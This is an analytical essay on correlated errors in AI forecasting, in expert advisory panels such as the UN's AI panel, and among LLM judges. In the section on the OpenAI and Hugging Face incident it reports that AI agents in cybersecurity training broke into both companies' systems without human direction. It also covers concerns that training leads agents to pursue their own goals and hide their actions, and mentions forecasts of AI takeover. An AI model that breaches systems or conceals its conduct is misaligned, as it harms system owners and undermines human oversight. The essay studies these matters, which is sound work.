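More recent forecasts show a similar pattern, with one exception. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated the pace of progress. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

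The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions for its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

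A panel needs members whose errors run in opposite directions. An average of the AI Futures Project's expectations and the superforecasters' would probably have been closer to the truth than either. Adding ordinary AI experts to a panel of superforecasters would have reduced its error but not cancelled it. In 2025, though, a chair who wanted opposite errors would have had to invite people whom many experts considered extreme, without knowing in which direction they would turn out to be wrong.

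Researchers may be able to measure these correlations better by using repeated forecasts from the same people. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and planned to question them about once a month. Once the answers to enough questions are known, researchers could calculate how often two members of the same profession, or of different professions, are wrong on the same questions.

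### A panel of 272 experts

Large panels with less of a track record already inform decisions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk, and 214 of them took part in all three rounds.

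The panel was less varied than the number of countries suggests. Of the 211 experts whose region the study lists, 43% were in North America and 36% in Europe. Three were in Latin America and the Caribbean and two in Africa. Universities employed 45% of those who gave an employer, and nine people worked for frontier AI companies. Saeri and colleagues recruited through conference lists, publications, professional networks and a public form for volunteers, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Nominations help reach specialists, but they also tend to bring in people who already know and read one another.

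The experts agreed most on extreme ratings. They used a five-point scale to rate how vulnerable each of seven groups, such as AI users and AI developers, was to each risk. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. By this standard, the experts reached a consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

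Arithmetic explains part of that contrast. If the median is the highest possible score, at least half of the experts must have chosen it, so the panel needs at most another 10% of them to meet the 60% requirement. A median in the middle of the scale doesn't guarantee similar agreement, because a panel split between "minimally" and "highly" vulnerable can have a median of "moderately" even if few members chose it.

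The experts agreed much less about which risks matter most. Each could name three top concerns out of the 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared on 27% of lists, followed by the concentration of power on 24% and disinformation on 22%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of lists, so the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance. But priorities depend partly on values, so this spread doesn't measure how independent the experts' factual judgments were.

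The severity ratings are closer to forecasts. On average, experts estimated a 21.5% chance (with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%) that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

That interval reflects the spread of the experts' answers but doesn't cover errors they all share. About 120 of the experts claimed expertise on this risk. If their errors correlated at 0.39, the average Cooke found on panels in other fields, their answers together would be worth about 2.5 independent judgements. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts, which could be one source of shared error.

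Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how far answers moved or converged between rounds, so it isn't clear how much the rounds changed anyone's mind. Experts saw histograms of everyone's earlier answers, which could have drawn them towards the middle of the group. But the survey also filled in their own previous answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

In the third round, the feedback on severity included AI-generated summaries of the experts' comments, with the full comments below. Experts who read only the summary all relied on the same account of those comments. If ratings converged after this feedback, experts may have learned from one another's reasons or given way to the majority, and the final ratings alone don't show which.

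### The forecasts that moved together in autumn 2026

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates for very powerful AI earlier, all within two weeks. They were responding to a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

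The AI Futures Project made the clearest revision. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All of them now expected that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown. Previously, the member who expected it soonest had given even odds of its arrival before 2029.

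The people involved have many ties to one another. Cotra (2026) argued on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR but did not work on its report and had not seen the unredacted version. In the post, Cotra thanks Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, for help with modelling, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for comments. Four days later, Kokotajlo and Lifland published the AI Futures Project's revision, in which they named METR's report as the biggest single influence.

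On 18 November, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gathered these and other reactions to the report. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thought that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Christiano for his podcast, now expected superintelligence by 2030.

These forecasters had shared METR as a source before. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged the speed of progress by METR's "time horizon", the length of software tasks that AI can complete. This length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. The AI Futures Project originally built its forecasting model around the same measure. By August 2026, it had added estimates of AI companies' revenue and of how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because it saw serious weaknesses in relying on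 METR's measure.

The November revision also used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, so their results confirm one another less than they appear to. The earliest date came from keeping only the runs of the group's model that matched METR's estimate. Another method extended a trend in Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it had automated. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the methods will be wrong together.

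These forecasters could have moved together without herding, by responding to the same evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2027 and another gives 40%. Both then read a report whose findings are six times as likely if the milestone will arrive by then as if it won't. The first should move to 40% and the second to 80%. Both make a large jump in the same week, although neither has seen the other's forecast.

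The forecasters' ties gave them the opportunity to herd. There is also slight evidence that people in this circle use one another as reference points. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. A commenter on the update first described their own dates by saying which of the two men they were closer to, but withdrew that description after checking their numbers.

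Other evidence counts against simple copying. The AI Futures Project published its calculations with its conclusions, so readers can check whether the dates follow from the evidence. The group had also published findings that pointed the other way, reporting in February that progress was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted. Mowshowitz notes that many people remained sceptical after the report, which would be surprising if everyone were following the same leaders.

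The agreement within the AI Futures Project also doesn't show whether the forecasters herded. Its members had different expectations in August, but they had much less room to disagree once they all required the same model to match the same estimate. Detecting herding would require knowing what each forecaster believed after reading METR's report but before hearing the others' views on it. Cotra's acknowledgements show that some of them were already discussing the report before they published.

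The forecasts can be highly correlated even if nobody herded, because an error in METR's report would affect all of them. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. With the same 80% share, AI's own contribution would then be a multiplier between about 1.2 and 2.4. The lower figure would have departed much less from the AI Futures Project's August model than 1.7 did. Each forecaster who studied the report may have caught mistakes in its reasoning, but none of them could repeat the investigation inside Anthropic. Counting METR's report, Cotra's post and the AI Futures Project's revision as three separate pieces of evidence about the company would mean counting much of the same evidence three times.

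## The panels that advise on frontier AI risk

Governments and companies usually ask a panel for a single agreed text rather than gathering forecasts one at a time. A text with 40 names on it can look like 40 independent confirmations even if everyone read the same METR report. On frontier AI, the main sources of advice are a UN scientific panel, the International AI Safety Report, the scientific panel under the EU's AI Act, and committees inside the AI companies. Outside evaluators sometimes check the company committees' conclusions. The table compares these arrangements, using OpenAI's committee as the company example.

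| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects members | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Governments nominate advisers; the chair leads a separate writing team | European Commission | OpenAI's leadership |
| Main evidence | Published research and company disclosures | Published research | Published research and information the Commission obtains from companies | The company's own tests |
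| Who drafts | Members, in working groups | Writing team | Members | Staff report to the group, which makes a recommendation |
| Separate judgements before discussion | No published requirement | No published requirement | AI Act doesn't require them | Framework doesn't require them |
| Dissent | General note that members may disagree | Text describes disputes among researchers | AI Act doesn't require publication | Framework doesn't require publication |

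### The UN panel

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats on the UN panel. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the Secretary-General drew up the list of candidates based on expertise, discipline, geography and gender, and gave some consideration to governments' nominations. The General Assembly appointed everyone on the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026).

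No country may have more than two nationals on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but nationality is a poor guide to where its members work. *Panel Members* lists only two people under the United States, but eight members hold posts at American universities. These eight include an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and a Latvian and a Senegalese at Princeton. The Egyptian member and one of the two Germans both work at ETH Zürich. Roughly three-quarters of the panel have university posts, mostly in computing. The members' training and methods therefore vary less than their nationalities suggest, though the range of countries is still useful because someone who builds AI tools for clinics in Kenya may notice failures that a Princeton professor would miss.

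The co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, described the panel's work to the General Assembly in June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members split by preference into seven working groups on subjects from AI science to child safety. Any member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. The whole panel met weekly, and a smaller editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group settled urgent questions. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

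With this openness, a fact that only one member knows has several chances to come up. But members could also hear one another's views for months before they agreed on a text, and neither co-chair mentioned a stage at which members recorded their own views first. Ressa said most of the 40 had never worked together before, so they at least began with few habits of deferring to one another.

The UN's AI panel had less than five months to write its first report and had to invent its procedures as it went. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries at the UN, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles. They therefore adopted a vague founding resolution and left the rules to the panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. By comparison, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has rules set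 by its member governments and takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its Preliminary Report as "a broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The panel's mandate is to document both agreement and disagreement. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the report smooths over the disagreements. They also ask what share of members must accept a statement for it to count as consensus, and what happens to minority views. Without answers, a reader can't tell whether 25 or 39 members support a given sentence.

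The threshold for agreement matters a great deal. Suppose any one of the 40 members could block a statement, and each independently accepted true statements 95% of the time. Only 13% of true statements would pass. A false statement that each member accepted half the time would almost never pass. If the members all reacted alike, 95% of true statements would pass, but so would half of such false statements. Correlated errors therefore make agreement among 40 people easier to reach, but also weaker evidence that a statement is true.

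Ressa told the General Assembly that a panel of 40 has to "build toward the center", and that governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her advice to governments is right if most of the statements that failed to win agreement were alarming. But requiring consensus also removes reassuring statements that a worried minority won't accept, and only the panel knows how many of each kind it dropped.

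### The Safety Report, the EU panel and the companies

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, came out of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. A writing team under Bengio produces the text and has the final say on it. Reviewers have come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from organizations such as RAND, the Royal Society and the Mozilla Foundation.

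About a hundred experts contribute to an edition, but most of them react to a draft by a much smaller group. They are like committee members who were given the same briefing, so their silence about a paragraph doesn't show that they checked it. But government nominees and company reviewers bring different interests, so someone is more likely to challenge a given claim.

The EU's AI Act sets stricter conditions for its scientific panel. The European Commission selects the members, who must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must make their declarations of interests public. Members can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, and the Commission can appoint them to evaluate a model on its behalf.

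Those last two powers could improve the panel's accuracy more than adding members would. If advisers can read only what a company has published, they all lack the same information. Requesting the missing test results may give them new evidence, provided the Commission agrees to make the request.

Committees inside AI companies see the most evidence but are the least independent. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group. Staff give the group reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The group makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and a board committee can review the decision. The group's members have more access than any outside panel to unreleased models and the people who built them. But they share an employer and colleagues and rely on the same tests, and the people who write their reports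 want to know whether they can ship the product.

Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute can break some of those links. The EU's voluntary code of practice expects companies that sign it to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. But a company usually chooses its own evaluator and has to grant it access. An evaluator that reviews the company's results instead of running its own tests adds another interpretation but no new evidence.

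### The same people and the same sources

Bengio chairs one of the two international assessments and co-chairs the other, and at least four other members of the UN panel worked on the January 2025 edition of the Safety Report. Hoda Heidari was one of its writers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to its advisory panel. The UN's nominee to that advisory panel was Amandeep Gill, who now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the secretariat provides support and doesn't direct the scientific work.

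Five members out of 40 can't dictate the text, and people who have worked on one large assessment are an obvious choice for the next. Their presence mainly reduces how much a government should learn from the two reports agreeing. If Bengio has persuaded both groups of something mistaken, the second report repeats the mistake and appears to confirm the first.

Both bodies have also emphasized AI agents. In February 2026, discussing the Safety Report, Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). In September, the UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to agents. Tucker and colleagues had complained in July that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrored the research of some of its best-known members. The panel had another good reason to pick agents, because a serious incident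 involving them had just happened. It hasn't published how it ranks topics, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

Different authors can also rely on the same measurements. The UN panel's Preliminary Report cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The finding comes from METR's time horizon measurements, which the Safety Report has also used. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project built their forecasts on them too. If METR's tasks differ from real work in some important way, all four will have overestimated progress.

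The Preliminary Report's account of AI's hacking abilities may rely on an even narrower set of sources. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a hostile blog post, traces the report's claims about Anthropic's Mythos model to two pages by Anthropic and a post by Mozilla, which was taking part in Anthropic's Glasswing project. Mozilla's post could contain first-hand evidence that Anthropic didn't have, so the three sources are better evidence than one would be, but they all come from the developer or its project partner.

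Tucker and colleagues make the same complaint about the whole report. They write that it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but then bases its claims about capabilities largely on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this.

Panels rely on the same few sources partly because few others exist. The Preliminary Report notes that the institutions needed for independent assessment "remain embryonic", that most countries can't inspect the systems they depend on, and that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their own risk thresholds. Fewer outsiders may therefore be able to test the models that seem most dangerous, which would make every panel more dependent on the developer and one or two evaluators.

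### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. On 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which lists what the panel drew on.

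| Source | What it could observe |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosures | Its agents, its tests and its own systems |
| Hugging Face's disclosures | Its own systems |
| METR's investigation | Records and people available after the event |
| Wider research | Other incidents and laboratory experiments |

The number of independent accounts depends on which claim we want to check. The claim that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems has two first-hand witnesses, OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI had reason to play the breach down, and Hugging Face had much less reason to protect OpenAI, so their agreement is strong evidence that the breach took place.

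Hugging Face could see what reached its own systems, but the evidence about why the agents behaved as they did, including their instructions, training and written reasoning, was all at OpenAI. METR was a separate organisation with its own judgement, but it investigated afterwards and had to work from records that someone else had kept. OpenAI and METR therefore interpreted essentially the same evidence on this question.

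The 40 panel members then interpreted those interpretations. Suppose OpenAI's account had a 20% chance of omitting something that would have changed the panel's conclusion. The members could not recover the omission from the account itself, however carefully they read it. If Hugging Face's records would reveal it half the time, the risk would fall to 10%. If METR had free access to OpenAI's records and would catch half of the remaining omissions, the risk would fall to 5%. If METR saw only what had gone into OpenAI's account, the risk would stay at 10%, however good its investigators were. Having more people sign the brief would not change any of these figures. Extra readers can still correct one another's misreadings, but in the earlier example of shared evidence, that benefit had nearly disappeared at 25 members.

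In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson of the incident is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. The panel is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do, though it declines to predict a severe loss of control. Other incidents and experiments can bear on the concern about training methods without relying on OpenAI's account, so the panel had more than one body of evidence on that point, although many of the experiments may share methods.

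Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accept that the breach happened but dispute what it means. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their account, a system will take harmful shortcuts if its developer gives it a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces norms weakly. They conclude that the breach raises questions about the company's conduct and legal liability, and that the panel mistakenly treated a failure of oversight as a scientific puzzle about machines.

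Tucker and colleagues also argue that both METR and the panel treat the text that agents produce as a record of a mind's thoughts, when it only reflects which outputs are plausible given the training data and the context. If they are right, METR and the panel made the same mistake for the same reason, and the panel's agreement with METR is no further evidence on this point. The brief includes a warning that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and don't imply a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues reply that the brief doesn't keep to this, for instance when it compares the agents' reasoning to motivated reasoning in people.

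The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be careless and also use training methods that produce agents that work around instructions. But the remedy depends on which explanation a panel adopts, and a panel of mostly computer scientists may be quicker to see the technical one. A lawyer or a security engineer who had read the same three accounts might have added more than a thirtieth AI researcher.

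The panel also worked fast. Its brief came out about two months after the incident ended, as an "advance unedited version". Oweke had noted in June that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Speed is valuable when agents are improving month by month, but it leaves less time for anyone to find evidence beyond the companies' and METR's accounts.

Panel members differed in how they talked about AI risk in public. On the day the brief appeared, several of them warned against apocalyptic language about AI, according to AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio distinguished between what scientists know and what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the latter. They were answering questions about former AI company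 employees, so they weren't dissenting from the brief, but their remarks suggest that members would give a range of answers if asked individually how likely a loss of control is.

### Industry and donor ties

Oweke writes that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for US technology companies. The panel's list includes people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, but nobody identified as an employee of OpenAI or Hugging Face. Governments widely agreed that the panel should be free of industry influence, but Oweke doubts it can be, given these jobs and the industry's role in funding AI research.

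The dispute over donors began with the Preliminary Report, which names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders but gives no amounts or conditions and includes no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues pointed out these omissions in July and said explicitly that they were not evidence of capture. The critique also has connections to the panel and one of its funders. Dignum, one of Tucker's colleagues on the critique, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has had grants from the Omidyar Network.

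On 25 September, four days after the brief, Nafeez Ahmed's *Byline Times* article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts". The UN's standing answer to questions about independence, given in the panel's FAQ, is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but the FAQ doesn't promise to make those disclosures public.

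Other scientific bodies handle declarations of interest differently. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database and that the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them, so someone other than the member decides whether an interest matters.

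A conflict of interest gives one person a reason to lean a particular way. Correlated error means that several people are wrong together, whatever the reason. Either can occur without the other. If the four company employees each shifted an estimate by 20 percentage points in the same direction, the average of all 40 members would move by 2 points. If all 40 gave half their weight to a single source that was 10 points off, the average would move by 5 points, and relying on that source would not be a conflict of interest they had to declare.

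Conflicts of interest can even offset one another. A Google DeepMind employee might go easy on AI companies in general, but might also be glad to see a rival's failure examined closely. Someone who has spent years warning about AI has a reputational stake in finding that the risks are serious. Excluding members with financial interests would remove the bias in favor of AI companies but keep the opposing one, so it could make the panel's average judgment less accurate. The panel would also lose some of the few people who have seen how frontier companies work from the inside.

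A well-placed member can have more influence than the arithmetic suggests, because a panel that drafts by consensus doesn't average its members' views. A member who knows a company's systems may persuade the rest of the panel on that subject, and one determined objector may be able to keep a sentence out of the text.

A donor can affect all 40 members at once, so a conflict of interest can cause correlated error. Funders could influence which meetings take place and which subjects get staff time without speaking to a member. Bengio credited the panel's April retreat in Madrid with much of its progress and asked governments to keep paying for such meetings. This does not mean that donors changed a finding, but if they did, the members' separate declarations of interest would probably not reveal it.

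### How many judgements are 40 members worth?

The formula for the effective number of judgements gives these results for a panel of 40 and for the nine-member panel used earlier. The last column assumes that each member is typically off by 12 percentage points.

| Error correlation ρ | Effective number, 9 members | Effective number, 40 members | Typical error of the average of 40 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
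| 0 | 9.0 | 40 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| 0.39 (Cooke's average) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 8.6 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from nine members to 40 adds only about half an independent judgement, though it would be a large improvement if the members were independent. For the same reason, the panel loses little by dividing its work among seven working groups. If members spread evenly, each group has about six people, who provide the equivalent of 2.4 independent judgements, compared with 3.1 for the whole panel.

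Nobody appears to have published a measurement of ρ for the UN panel or for any of the other bodies described here. ρ couldn't be measured from the UN panel's publications, because they give a single agreed text instead of each member's answers, and much of that text is about developments that can't be scored yet.

Cooke's figure of 0.39 is the nearest available guide, but the UN panel's could be higher or lower. Cooke's experts all worked in the field they were asked about. The UN panel includes a philosopher, a physician and a scholar of children's rights, so its errors might be more varied. But its members have talked several times a week and drawn on the same few evaluators, and the panel may contain the same clusters of opinion found among AI experts.

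The table also describes a panel whose chair averages 40 estimates, which the UN panel doesn't do. The UN panel's brief states that no reliable estimate exists of how likely the worst outcomes are, so there is nothing to average on that question. Where members do have numerical opinions, the panel would have to collect them to get even the modest gain in the table.

### Panels as summaries and as sources of legitimacy

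A defender of these panels could answer that these objections misunderstand their purpose, which is to synthesise evidence rather than vote on whether a model is safe. United Nations University (2025) describes the usual arrangement in the UN system as an institution designed to synthesise scientific evidence for policymakers. The General Assembly gave this task to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose *Preliminary Report* page describes the result as "a common scientific starting point" for governments.

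Independent votes matter much less for a summary than for a verdict. The members of a good review team should read one another's work, correct mistakes and end up with the same understanding of the literature. Their errors may then be almost perfectly correlated, but the summary can still be better than anything they could have written separately, just as pooling all the test results in the earlier example gave a better estimate than averaging nine partly informed ones. A good summary depends most on a thorough search and on people who know each field, and having forty members from many disciplines helps with both.

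This defence is strongest where the literature is large and comes from many research groups, as with AI in radiology. It is weaker on frontier risk, where much of the evidence comes from the developers and a few evaluators. There the panel has to judge how far to trust a company's account and whether one incident reveals a general danger. Panel members can make these judgements independently or copy them from others.

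The panel also exists to make scientific advice acceptable to governments. In remarks quoted by Euronews (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said it would let all countries "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. A government that can't test a frontier model may reasonably distrust an assessment by American companies or the British government. It has more reason to accept one from a panel that it helped appoint and that includes people from its own region. A panel of forty may be larger than accuracy alone would justify, though it may still be too small to represent 193 countries.

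Oweke argues that legitimacy and accuracy can conflict. Governments trust a panel that responds to their concerns, but scientific credibility depends on freedom to report what governments would prefer not to hear. The UN panel's findings don't need the approval of the UN or its members, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. The UN panel's independence protects its text from political bargaining, but governments that had no say in the text may feel less bound by it. The US vote against the panel is a particular weakness because American companies develop so many of the leading models.

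A drawback of a common starting point is that every government that uses the report shares its errors. Suppose nine governments would each judge a question about AI correctly 60% of the time if they worked separately, and that a shared report raises this to 80% but makes them all right or wrong together. Each government is more accurate with the report, and the shared judgement is also more accurate than a majority vote of the nine separate ones, which would be right 73% of the time. But the chance that all nine are wrong at once rises from 0.03% to 20%, and in that case no government has a correct assessment with which to challenge the others.

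## AI models as panel members and as aids to panellists

Measuring correlated errors is much easier with AI models than with human experts, because a researcher can put thousands of questions with known answers to dozens of models. The results are relevant to expert advice because an organisation can poll several models as a panel, for instance to grade another model's answers or forecast events. They are also relevant to human panels, whose members can each consult the same few models before giving their own views.

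### Nine models, two independent judgements

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families (groups of models from one developer), including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

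The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On average, a single model was right 68% of the time and the majority 72%. Kohli also simulated nine models with the same error rates voting independently, and their majority was right 94% of the time. Majority voting therefore improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points, compared with 26 in the simulation.

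Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items.

| Task | Effective number | Majority of nine | Best single model | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Same task, different sentences | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

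The best single model did about as well as the panel on the first task and better on the others, though nobody could have identified that model without an answer key. When all nine models gave the same answer on the first task, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent models would almost never have all given the same wrong answer.

Using models from different developers helped little. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

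Kohli reports an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators and concludes that people are about twice as independent as models, but the calculation doesn't support this. Kohli simulated a human panel by drawing ten answers at random from the pool for each item. Answers drawn this way are independent once the item is fixed, so the simulation leaves out any correlation that comes from panellists reading the same briefing or following one another. The answer key also came from the same annotators, so if most of them misread an item, their mistake was counted as correct. The human figure is a useful baseline for how much correlation ambiguous items produce by themselves, but it doesn't measure the correlation in a real panel.

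### Why better weighting recovered little

Kohli tried three alternatives to a simple majority vote. Weighting models by their accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on the first task from 72.0% to 72.2%. The weights were nearly equal because each model was right between 64% and 72% of the time. The second method inferred each model's reliability from its agreement with the others. This rewards shared errors, and accuracy fell to 70.7%. The third gave less weight to models whose errors overlapped with others'. It closed a fifth of the gap when models compared AI answers, but it made the panel less accurate at choosing explanations.

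All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so no weighting of their answers could have been right on those. At least one model was right on each of the other 949. Picking a correct model every time would have given 95% accuracy, but fixed weights cannot adjust to which models are right on each pair.

The test has several limits. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement, so the items were probably harder to settle than ordinary questions. On the most disputed items, the "correct" answer may just be the more popular reading, and 36 of the 51 items that every model got wrong came from the most disputed third. But ambiguity can't fully explain the low effective number, which was still only 2.7 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and a safety judgement is very different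 from a question about two sentences.

### Larger panels and newer models

Adding more models does not solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on Kohli's first three tasks and found an effective number of 2.0 to 2.2, no higher than for Kohli's nine models.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. This illustrates Kaniovski's result that pairwise correlations don't determine how often everyone is wrong together. Seventeen is a small number of problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model.

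Chen also gave an easier mix of questions to 15 models. The best model answered 92% of the questions correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 97% of them. Programs that tried to pick the right model for each question closed almost none of the five-point gap.

Stronger models also seem to make more similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Any test-takers would likely show some of this overlap, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But the overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

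Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, which suggests that the trend doesn't arise mainly because strong models fail only on the hardest questions, where all models fail. A panel of stronger models can still be more accurate than a panel of weaker ones, but less of its accuracy will come from combining the models' answers.

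One cause of models' shared errors may be the training that teaches them to give answers people prefer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same model before and after this training. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. In another test, ten copies of one small model were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and using 40 copies barely raised that number. The experiments used quiz questions about common misconceptions, and their results help more to explain agreement between copies of one model than agreement between different companies' models.

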